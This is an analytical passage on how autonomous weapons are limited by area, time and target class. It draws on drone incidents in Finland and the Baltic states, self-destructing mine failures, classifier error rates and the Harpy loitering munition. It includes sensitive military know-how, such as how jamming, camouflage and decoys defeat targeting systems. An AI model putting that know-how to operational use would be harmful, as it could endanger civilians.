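The lights might have helped a pilot, but not a missile that had lost its target. The radar was in Yugoslavia when the pilot fired, so a check on the target's position at launch would have allowed the shot. Only a limit on the missile's flight, such as a stored border and an instruction to dive before crossing it, could have kept it out of Bulgaria. Someone would still have had to choose beforehand where it would come down.

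### Drones over Finland and the Baltic states

Navigation failures have since become more frequent. Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, dates an increase in satellite interference in Finland to January 2024, when Ukraine began attacking Russian energy sites with drones. It thinks the interference is most likely a side effect of Russian efforts to protect those sites.

Four Ukrainian drones came down in Finland in March and April 2026. Finnish investigators concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation (GNSS) over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed them off course, according to Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that each drone carried a few kilograms of explosive. One blew up when it hit trees, and the authorities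 destroyed the other three in controlled explosions. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine had already apologised and blamed Russian electronic warfare, as DW reported at the time, and the prosecutor closed the case in September.

Wind can make these errors large. A drone that loses its satellite fixes and has poor inertial sensors may just hold its heading and airspeed. A crosswind of 36 km/h would then carry it 18 km sideways in half an hour, nearly twice the width of the hypothetical box and far more than a 1.5 km margin could absorb.

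The damage was worse in Latvia, where two Ukrainian drones flew in from Russian airspace on 7 May and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, but the defence minister resigned within days (Höller 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted the drones with electronic warfare. Höller treats this statement as the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic, though Ukraine has an obvious interest in that explanation. The Finnish case is the best documented of these, and its investigators found that jamming and weather were enough to explain what happened there.

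Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days in 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six came down there, including one that hit a power station's chimney on 25 March. Possible causes include route-setting errors and Russian jamming or air-defence fire. Herem said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby targets in Russia, so fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia. Even that rate can cause regular alarms. On the night of 11 November, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace, NATO scrambled jets and residents received warnings to take shelter, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

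Ukraine seems to have sent these drones to fixed sites, so they are evidence about navigation, not about weapons that choose their own targets. The drones still matter for area limits because a geofence uses the same position estimate that steers the drone. An error that takes the drone across a border can also make the geofence register it as inside the permitted area.

### What to do when the position is lost

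A drone that cannot reliably determine its position cannot confirm that a target is in the permitted area, so under the firing rule it should hold fire. It could then fly home, land at a site chosen in advance, or circle until the positioning signal returns.

An enemy can exploit each of these responses. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer explains that some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer's unit switches its jammer on and off so that such a drone goes back and forth until it runs out of fuel. A safe response to jamming therefore gives the enemy an easy way to defeat the weapon, and a military that loses enough drones like this may tell its engineers to let them attack even when jammed.

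An attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 killed nine people and injured 47. It damaged four apartment buildings, the opera house and the German embassy. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had cut Russia's Shahed drones off from both satellite navigation and radio control. The drones then relied on their onboard systems to find targets and hit the city "anywhere", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Russia had sent the drones against a city, so the attack is not an example of carefully set limits failing. But if Beskrestnov is right, the jamming left the drones still able to attack, with nobody in control of where they struck.

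### What an area limit leaves out

Even with perfect navigation, an area limit does not control who else is in the box, as with the delivery van in the hypothetical mission. In a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the box would hold 300,000 people. Shrinking it by the full margin, to 49 square kilometres, would still leave about 147,000 people inside. The same box on the open sea might contain five ships, and a patrol aircraft could identify all of them before launch.

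The difference also affects how likely the weapon is to mistake something for a target. If the classifier from the earlier example, which errs once in a thousand times, assessed five ships, the chance of at least one false match would be about 0.5 per cent. For two thousand vehicles on city streets, the chance would be about 86 per cent.

Navigation errors also matter more in a city, because 20 metres can separate a military headquarters from a block of flats. At sea, a drone that strays 1.5 km will usually be over empty water, unless a shipping lane or a neutral coast lies just beyond the edge. An area limit can therefore provide much of the protection at sea if the area is far from other traffic, but it provides very little in a city. Image-based navigation, however, works well over streets and rivers but has nothing to match over waves.

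## Limits on how long a weapon may act

Time is much easier for a weapon to measure than position. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about half a second a day and needs no outside signal, so a drone that counts the minutes since launch can stop on time even under jamming. If its software takes the time from navigation satellites instead, a spoofer could shift the deadline. States have put time limits on mines for more than a century, and their record gives some idea of how well timers work outside a test range.

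### The one-hour rule of 1907

Hague Convention VIII, a 1907 treaty on sea mines, forbade navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour "after the person who laid them ceases to control them" (US State Department text). Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed.

All three rules require a weapon to become harmless once it is no longer where people meant it to be. Nobody can keep a drifting mine inside an area, but a one-hour limit has much the same effect, because in a current of 3 km/h the mine travels at most three kilometres before it becomes harmless. Anchored mines that stayed in place had no fixed deadline. States promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time" and, if nobody was watching the mines any longer, to warn shipowners about the danger zones as soon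 as military needs allowed.

The treaty had large gaps. It applied only if every country in a war had joined it, and countries whose mines could not meet the rules only had to convert them "as soon as possible". A later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also covers only mines that explode on contact, which leaves out modern influence mines, which sense a ship without touching it. The study still concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that become binding through states' practice.

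### One mine in ten after 30 days, one in a thousand after 120

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets the best-known numerical standard for land mines. It covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or rockets scatter from a distance. Makers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, usually by letting an essential battery run flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

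If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month and up to ten to still work after four months. If 1,000 do remain, the backup can fail in only one of every hundred. The backup complements the self-destruct mechanism because a flat battery, which may prevent the timed explosion, also stops the mine from working as designed.

The figures are standards for design and construction, so an army does not break them merely because a particular minefield performs worse. They apply only to activated mines, which excludes any that landed without arming. The protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires self-destruction or neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". Governments could also put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years.

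Some governments reject the idea that a timer makes an anti-personnel mine acceptable. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention prohibits these mines whether or not they self-destruct. In November and December 2024, the United States, which has not joined the convention, announced two transfers of self-destructing mines to Ukraine, which has joined it. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* calls Ukraine's acquisition of them a serious violation.

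### What the timers did in Kuwait

US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Nearly all were Gators, which aircraft drop in cluster bombs that mix antitank and anti-personnel mines. Crews could set the mines to last four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A mine self-destructs between 80 and 100 per cent of the way through its set time, so one set for 15 days may go off at any point in the last three days.

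The Department of Defense put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99 per cent, which implies about 12 failures among 118,000 mines. After the war Kuwait divided its battlefield into seven sectors for clearance. CMS, the American company that cleared one of them, recorded 1,977 American mines that had not exploded.

That count is flawed, because it includes 746 mines of an artillery-fired antitank type and the department said its forces had fired only 432 of them. Without any artillery-fired mines, the count is still 1,046 Gators, or 0.9 per cent of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped. That is about 90 times the failure rate the department claimed, and the count covers only one sector.

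Some defence experts suggested that US forces had used many thousands more mines than the records showed. That could explain part of the gap, but at a failure rate of one in 10,000, aircraft would have had to drop more than ten million Gators to produce 1,046 failures. US forces took only about 2.2 million mines of all types to the region.

A better explanation is that many of these mines never armed. In one set of Gator tests, 3 per cent of the antitank mines and 5 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing failed to arm. Those rates would have left several thousand inert mines across the war zone, more than CMS found. A mine that never armed has not exceeded its time limit, though people still have to treat it as dangerous. But former CMS staff, most of them experienced in bomb disposal, told GAO that the mines had failed to self-destruct as designed. They also described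 what they took to be Gators exploding for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

The Department of Defense replied that the draft report contained factual errors and speculation. It questioned the company's data without supplying any of its own. The Department's project manager for mines had visited the clearance work in 1992 and judged the recording thorough and accurate.

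Over 14 years, testers at a proving ground laid almost 67,000 self-destructing mines and found none still live afterwards. If those trials were independent and resembled combat, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one mine in 22,000 stays live. But in combat, mines are also used on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, which make them less reliable, according to the Army's field manuals. One manual put the share that fail to self-destruct as intended at 2 to 5 per cent.

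Later tests also found problems. An Army study in 2000 reported that more than 7 per cent of one type of artillery-fired antitank mine were duds with short timers, and more than 10 per cent with long ones. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. GAO describes 32 of these failures: 24 mines had not armed, six exploded early, one exploded late and one was a dud that could still have exploded. The late explosion and the dud matter most for a time limit, and those two alone make a failure rate of about one in 280, far worse than one in 10,000.

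Soldiers acted as if they did not fully trust the timers. Bomb-disposal teams were told to wait 22 days, the longest setting plus a safety margin of about half that time, before approaching unexploded Gators. Some commanders avoided using mines where their own troops might later have to pass.

The Gator seems to have been used in combat again in March 2026, when Iranian media published pictures of mines near the city of Shiraz. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) identified one as an air-dropped antitank Gator. According to CBS News, the investigative group Bellingcat noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have the system, and US Central Command declined to comment. The Iranian news agency Tasnim, quoted by TWZ, said several people had died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that these mines can explode when civilians move them. None of these reports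 establishes whether the timers worked, and a mine can kill someone well before its timer runs out.

### How an authorisation goes out of date

Even with a perfectly reliable timer, the situation can change after the commander approves the mission. Friendly troops or a column of refugees may enter the area where the weapon may act, and either could have led the commander to refuse approval.

Suppose that changes of this kind occur in the box of the hypothetical drone mission at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours, and that each is independent of the others. The chance of at least one within t hours is then:

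P = 1 − exp(−0.2t)

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances that nothing changes in each successive moment. P is about 10 per cent after 30 minutes and about 70 per cent after six hours. At the same rate, it would be 55 per cent after four hours, the shortest setting on the Gulf War mines, and almost 100 per cent after 48 hours.

P is the chance that the authorisation has gone out of date. This is higher than the chance of a wrongful attack, because the drone may never find the refugees or its firing conditions may exclude them. The rate of 0.2 is an illustration. Real changes tend to come in bursts, because a breakthrough or a ceasefire can overturn many assumptions within minutes. A commander who plans with an average from quiet days will underestimate the danger on the day of an attack.

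The formula also shows how the limits on time and area combine. If changes are spread evenly over the ground, half as many occur in a box half the size. Halving both the area and the duration of the 30-minute mission would reduce the chance of a relevant change from about 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

Information about an area ages from the last time somebody looked at it, which may be well before launch. In Just Security's example of the tank formation, the reconnaissance was already 20 minutes old when the brigade sent its drones. A half-hour mission would therefore end 50 minutes after the last look, and the chance of a relevant change would be 15 per cent, not the 10 per cent found by counting from launch. A commander willing to accept only a 5 per cent chance would have about 15 minutes from the last look, so the authorisation would have expired before the drones took off. Setting the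 deadline from the last observation would be safer, but a timer that starts at launch is simpler to build.

### Timer, recall and renewal

A timer can't adjust to events during the mission, but two other methods let people respond to them. An operator can stop the weapon with a recall signal, or the weapon can have a renewal requirement, which means it stops unless an operator regularly tells it to continue. After the Gulf War, Army officials wanted something like a recall signal for the older American mines that had no timers. They said soldiers needed to be able to switch these mines on and off, or destroy them, from a distance.

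The methods differ most when communications fail. The table assumes a six-hour mission with a final timer in every case. The last row also assumes a renewal every 15 minutes.

| Method | If the situation changes and the link works | If the link fails after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Timer only | The weapon continues to the end of the six hours | The weapon continues for five more hours |
| Recall signal | The weapon stops when the operator sends the signal | The weapon continues for five more hours |
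| Renewal | The weapon stops within 15 minutes if the operator withholds renewal | The weapon stops within 15 minutes |

A recall signal is the fastest of the three while the link works, but if the link fails, it provides no protection beyond the timer. At 0.2 relevant changes an hour, the chance of at least one in the remaining five hours is 63 per cent, and nobody could stop the weapon in response. With renewal, the weapon runs for at most another 15 minutes, and the chance of a relevant change in that time is about 5 per cent.

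Requiring renewal lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming it, much as the Ukrainian unit described earlier does with drones that turn back when they lose their signal. Ordinary radio faults are easier to deal with. A six-hour mission needs 23 renewals, and if one message in ten fails to arrive, the weapon has only a 9 per cent chance of receiving them all. Sending each message three times raises that to about 98 per cent if the losses are independent. Repetition does not help against jamming, which blocks all three copies.

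Recall signals and renewal messages both need protection against forgery. An enemy who could imitate a recall signal could stop every drone in the air. Renewal messages also need a serial number or a time stamp. Without one, someone could record a genuine message and replay it to keep a weapon active after its operator had decided to stop it.

How useful a renewal is also depends on what the operator does before sending the message. If somebody checks the area again, the information is fresh and the calculation starts from zero. Renewal shows only that the radio works if the operator presses a button every 15 minutes without new pictures, or if software sends the message automatically.

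Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, but it contains elements of all three methods. Its rule that a weapon must finish in time, or else stop or ask the operator, combines a timer with a renewal. The Department of Defense also wants to be able to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, which for a weapon in flight would usually require a recall signal. The directive doesn't limit how often timers may fail or require regular renewal during a mission.

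Some weapons are designed to keep going when they lose their link. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target that an operator had selected. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Continuing is easier to defend in such cases because a person has only just chosen the target. If the final dive lasts 30 seconds, the chance of a relevant change at the rate used here is below 0.2 per cent. The chance is much higher for a drone that loses its link at the start of a six-hour search, when no person has just chosen a target.

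Designers could combine renewal with a short grace period, so that a weapon that loses contact may continue for, for example, ten more minutes. The Hague rule for drifting mines was similar, since its hour began only when the person who laid the mine lost control of it. A grace period would let a drone finish an attack through a brief loss of signal. But a commander who expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to lengthen it, and if it lasts as long as the mission, the renewal requirement has no effect once the link is gone. The hardware can restrict that choice. In 1991, a crew could set a Gator for at most 15 days. A drone's mission file may accept any number unless its makers cap it. Without a cap, the only firm limit is the fuel or battery charge on board.

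## Limits on what kind of target a weapon may attack

Only two of the limits in an envelope, the target class and the firing conditions, can protect the delivery van in the hypothetical box. A commander can write "armoured vehicles" in an order, but a camera records only light and a radar records only echoes, so engineers have to turn the words into a test on sensor readings.

### How a class becomes a test

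*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from the British non-profit Article 36, calls such a test a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Land mines have some of the simplest profiles. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kg.

Designers can also combine several measurements, each with its own threshold. A drone might search for objects five to ten metres long that have a hot engine and move at less than 80 km/h. Most tanks would pass this test, but so would a delivery van. A stored signature can be more specific, because the weapon compares a whole pattern with one on file. Some torpedoes recognise ships by their sound in this way, and other weapons recognise a radar by its emissions.

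Engineers train an image classifier on large numbers of labelled pictures instead of writing the test by hand. Training adjusts the classifier until it usually produces the right label. In flight, it scores each object, and the drone treats the object as armour if the score passes a threshold. People may be unable to work out which features raise the score. Article 36 adds that objects such software wrongly matches may look nothing like the target to a person.

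All these methods detect a stand-in for the target class. A 10 kg threshold stands in for "enemy soldier", but a child or a cow also weighs more than 10 kg. A narrow profile matches fewer wrong objects, but it may also reject a real target that the sensor detects from an unusual angle.

### False alarms and missed detections

A missed detection is a real target that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is anything else it flags as a target. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of research on radar images, lists a high detection rate with few false alarms among the field's goals. Engineers who set the score threshold have to accept more of one error to get fewer of the other, as with the stricter classifier described earlier.

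Suppose the hypothetical drone's classifier detects 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. The table shows what it would flag if it saw every vehicle in the box once.

| Vehicles in the box | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 armoured, 2,000 other | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 armoured, 50 other | 19 | 0.5 | 3% |
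| 0 armoured, 2,000 other | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, but how well a class limit works depends on the area where it is used. On the busy roads of the first row, more than half of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though it correctly classifies 99 per cent of civilian traffic. If the drone attacks the first two vehicles it flags, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 77 per cent in the first row and 5 per cent in the second. In the last row, the tanks leave before the drone arrives, but it still flags 20 vehicles, all of them wrongly.

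Heavier traffic can cancel the gain from a better classifier. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to one in 4,000 to limit the busy box to half a wrongly flagged vehicle on average, as in the quiet box. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates, and requiring both to agree, would be enough if their mistakes were independent. It would leave 18 real targets and 0.2 wrong ones. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a large tractor with a hot engine may resemble armour in both camera images and heat readings. Checking the same tractor twice with one camera would help even less.

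Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons may work over the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where the enemy hides among civilians. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and once authorised fire on the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded. The case shows that people make such errors too, even when several sources agree.

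### What the right class leaves unsettled

A weapon whose classifier never erred could still make unlawful attacks, as the earlier cases of the surrendering crew and the captured vehicle show. It could also attack its own army. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a drone that recognises T-72s perfectly may still hit one from its own side. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) reports that participants in a workshop on the law of war argued that some rules require judgements based on context that nobody can translate into technical indicators.

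The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal problem. A tank or a warship is a military objective "by nature", so its status rarely changes between launch and attack. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it carries them. A target profile for such lorries would also match similar lorries carrying fleeing families.

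The ICRC also considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. On this view, launching the mission over busy roads would be unlawful, because its commander should expect about 20 false alarms. The quiet box is harder to judge because the ICRC does not say how small the risk of striking civilian vehicles must be for an attack to be lawful.

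Designers could add profiles of things to spare, such as vehicles with a red cross. Article 36 objects that this method protects only what the software can recognise, whereas the law presumes things to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and mud can hide the marking. If armies learned that a red cross stops an attack, some might paint it on their tanks. Article 36 is more favourable to a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few kinds of protected object appear there and radar can identify them.

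### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

Since 2003, the US Air Force has used munitions that recognise vehicles by themselves. Its Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a cluster bomb for attacking massed armour and other ground vehicles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The bomb releases ten canisters, each carrying four copper disks called skeets. A parachute slows each canister and a rocket motor then lifts it, after which the canister throws out its skeets, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal.

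Each skeet scans the ground with a laser and an infrared sensor, which together can detect the shape and heat of a vehicle. If it finds a match, it explodes and fires a copper slug that can pierce armour. If it finds nothing, it explodes at a preset time. Jenzen-Jones, an arms researcher, notes that this lets the munition attack individual targets instead of saturating the whole area, as older cluster bombs do.

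A profile based on shape and heat is broad, and a civilian lorry might fit it as well as a military one. The design partly compensates by limiting the skeets to a brief search close to where the bomb opens. The same sensors provide much less protection if a crew drops the bomb on a motorway than on a column of tanks in open country, where the skeets will meet few other vehicles.

US forces first used the weapon in Iraq in 2003 and have used it in combat only once since. In Yemen, attacks with it wounded at least two civilians, according to a Human Rights Watch account quoted by the Open Source Munitions Portal. The portal's accompanying photograph, from April 2015, shows one canister with two skeets still attached. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of another failed canister, also with two skeets attached, from an attack on a cement factory's quarry on 15 February 2016. These were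 mechanical failures, because the skeets never left their canisters to test a target. They are little evidence of how often working skeets pick the wrong vehicle, and nobody seems to have published that rate.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined, exempts some munitions of this kind. To be exempt, a munition must have fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon has too many submunitions to qualify, whether one counts its canisters or its skeets. The cap limits the risk that at least one submunition hits the wrong thing. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, that risk would be 33 per cent for 40 submunitions but about 9 per cent for nine.

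### Recognition tests in unfamiliar conditions

The calculation for the drone used fixed error rates, but published tests show that a classifier's performance can change sharply with its surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined software that identifies vehicles in radar images. On a standard set of ten military vehicles, a modern network scored 99 per cent. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on only the ground around them, it still scored 73 per cent, although guessing would have scored 10.

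A shortcut like this fails when the landscape changes. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the network scored 97 per cent in the landscapes it had trained on and 23 per cent in new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new landscapes to 31 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training, averaging 57 per cent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

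Shaya also tried an incomplete library, in which most types had training images from the test angle and a few did not. At a 45-degree gap, the network identified those few types only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had such images. It mostly mistook them for types in the library. A weapon whose makers have collected many pictures of tanks but few of local farm machinery could have a similar problem, though Shaya did not test that case.

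These scores measure confusion among vehicle types, so they can't replace the 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the table. A network that confuses two models of van may never label either one a tank. But the scores are a good reason to doubt that a false-alarm rate measured in one landscape will hold in another. If the drone's rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, it would raise 100 wrong flags in the busy box.

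Ordinary photographs pose similar difficulties. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), from the Dutch institute TNO, ran one classifier on 289 images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. They point out that nobody can test every possible image, so makers have to judge a classifier by a limited sample. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested recognition of 18 types of military vehicle when partly hidden. It concluded that neither a larger model nor good accuracy in clear view guarantees that a classifier will stay accurate when vehicles are partly hidden.

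The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental targeting program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well in perfect conditions, but that its real success rate was closer to 25 per cent after a subtle change.

### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, for example by camouflaging its vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, another team at TNO, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on ordinary pictures and 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles, on a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible in close-up, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart, which matters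 if one type belongs to the enemy and the other to an ally.

The detector's score rose to 69.9 when Stein and colleagues added training pictures on which an AI image editor had painted camouflage. Even crude black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6. But engineers can prepare such a detector only for disguises they expect. Russian forces have painted vivid stripes on vehicles, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the laboratory said the stripes make vehicles unlike a classifier's training images, but that any one design would work only briefly, until engineers retrained the software.

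Disguise can hide an object without making it look harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes a test in which printed patterns on boats' hulls made one camera detector miss the boat in 6 of 33 images and another miss it in 8 of 35. None of the patterns made a detector label a boat as harmless. The samples are small, but they suggest that a second sensor could help, since a radar contact that the camera detector misses is itself a warning. When radar and camera results conflict in this way, the safer response for a weapon authorised in advance is to hold fire.

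Decoys are meant to cause false alarms instead. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia is buying inflatable tanks and fighter jets from Chinese factories for a few hundred dollars each. If the hypothetical drone flagged decoys as often as it flags real armour, ten decoys would add an average of 9.5 false targets in the quiet box, and about a third of the objects it flagged there would be decoys. If the drone were limited to two attacks, two decoys could use up both. Destroying a decoy in an empty field harms nobody, but an enemy could just as easily place one beside a school, where an attack could harm people nearby.

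How well decoys fool automatic weapons in combat remains unclear. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that armies should aim deception at the enemy's whole chain of sensors and software. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, which is a reason for caution, but describes the effect on automated classifiers as proposed, not observed. Software trained on confirmed decoys may also learn to reject them.

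### Objects but not people

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and limits the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Part of the case for this is technical. A tank looks much the same from one hour to the next and remains a military object, but a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains legal protection within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may resemble one about to raise it. Governments also disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to talk.

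Civilians also rarely own tanks, but a fighter and a farmer can't be told apart by shape or heat pattern. A target profile that matches people would match everyone in the area where the weapon may attack. Even if the software could recognise fighters, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 300 wrong matches in an area where 300,000 people lived.

One objection to an objects-only rule is that objects can contain people. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a warship may have hundreds on board. If a tank's crew wants to surrender, the rule does not protect them, because the tank still matches its target profile. Article 36 answers that its objection to profiling people is separate from any objection to harming them. It considers selecting a person as a target from a few data points dehumanising, regardless of who else may die in attacks on vehicles. That moral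 position is coherent, but it offers the tank's crew no protection. The technical argument for the rule is narrower but stronger where bystanders are concerned, because a profile for tanks excludes nearly all civilians, which a profile for people cannot do.

The rule is also easier to check in some weapons than in others. A mine that needs 150 kg to set it off will not explode under a person on foot, although it may under a loaded car or a bus, and an inspector can test the threshold with weights. A drone's software is harder to check. The commander in the hypothetical mission may want the drone to hold fire if it sees people near the vehicle, so the drone must be able to recognise people. An engineer could then change "hold fire if a person is present" to "attack if a person is present" with a small edit to the code, and the drone would look the same from outside.

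## Loitering munitions that seek radar emissions

An air-defence radar has to transmit to detect aircraft, and a weapon with a suitable receiver can follow the transmission to its source. Recognising a signal is also easier in some ways than recognising a vehicle in a picture. This helps explain why radar-seeking weapons are the usual example of weapons launched at a whole class of targets.

The Harpy is a loitering munition made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). Armed forces use it to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, or to make radar crews switch them off while friendly aircraft pass. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and the company advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Its main limits are the area it searches and a stored library of radar signals.

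### A mission from launch to impact

The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article prepared with IAI's help, describes a typical Harpy flight. Operators program the weapon on the ground, and its onboard database lists known air-defence radars. A rocket launches it from a canister, usually on a truck, then its wings unfold and a piston engine takes over. It flies by itself to the chosen area and circles there while its receiver searches for signals.

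A receiver can measure a radar's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. If an entry in the weapon's target library covers 3.0 to 3.1 gigahertz and about 1,000 pulses a second, a signal at 3.05 gigahertz with that pulse rate would match, but a ship's navigation radar at 9.4 gigahertz would not. Engineers have to allow some tolerance because radars vary and measurements contain errors, but a wider tolerance admits more of the wrong radars, just as a lower threshold in an image classifier admits more false matches.

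After finding a match, the Harpy dives on the radar, if possible from directly above, where most air-defence systems cannot detect or hit it. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling. Its software therefore keeps checking one of its firing conditions after the attack has begun. Radar crews can save themselves by switching the radar off, but then they can't see approaching aircraft, which is much of what the Harpy's users want.

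If no radar transmits, the newer Harpy NG can attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area, depending on its programming, according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). Ditching ends the mission without an attack, but someone must have picked an area where a falling warhead will hurt nobody. Attacking a secondary target is riskier. If people chose it before launch, their information may be hours old, and there may be no signal to confirm that anything is still there.

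Published figures for the Harpy differ. Watts and Bode, citing IAI, give a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives the Harpy NG about six hours of loitering and a 15 kg warhead, the same weight as its predecessor's. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) uses a maximum range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h. If 200 km is the distance to the search area, a Harpy with nine hours' endurance flying at 185 km/h would arrive after about 65 minutes and could search for almost eight hours.

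Such a long flight makes the area limit harder to enforce. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a page from the weapon's American marketer, advertises missions of up to nine hours even where satellite navigation does not work. At the drift of 1.5 km an hour used earlier, an uncorrected inertial system would be off by about 13.5 km after nine hours. The Harpy would still hit a radar, because it homes in on the signal, but that radar might be outside the permitted area.

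A receiver also measures a signal's direction more easily than its distance. At its maximum altitude of about 4,600 metres, the Harpy could pick up radars more than 200 km away. To work out whether a radar is inside the area, software can take bearings from two points and see where they cross. If the points are 10 km apart, the radar is 30 km away and each bearing is wrong by about one degree, the estimated distance will typically be off by about two kilometres. Designers could allow for this error with a margin, as for navigation errors.

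### Harop, HARM and Tacit Rainbow

IAI also makes the Harop, which looks much like the Harpy but searches with a camera instead of a radar receiver. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists its endurance as nine hours and says an operator can abort the attack. According to The Aviationist, the operator watches the video over a two-way radio link with a range of about 200 km, picks a target and starts the attack. The camera lets the Harop attack tanks, command posts and other targets that emit no signal. Some analysts have described it as a weapon that homes in on radars by itself, which conflicts with IAI's account.

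The Harop's brochure promises immunity to the jamming of satellite navigation. That doesn't protect the radio link, on which the operator's control depends.

The smaller Mini Harpy carries both a radar receiver and a camera, and IAI offers it either with a person in the loop or as a fully autonomous weapon. Watts and Bode report that the receiver can direct the camera towards a signal, so an operator can look at the target before approving an attack. The operator might then notice something the Harpy's receiver could not detect, such as a house next to the radar.

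The HARM, the American missile that strayed to Sofia in 1999, is much faster. Scharre and Horowitz give it a range of 90 km and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Aircrews normally fire it at a radar they have already detected.

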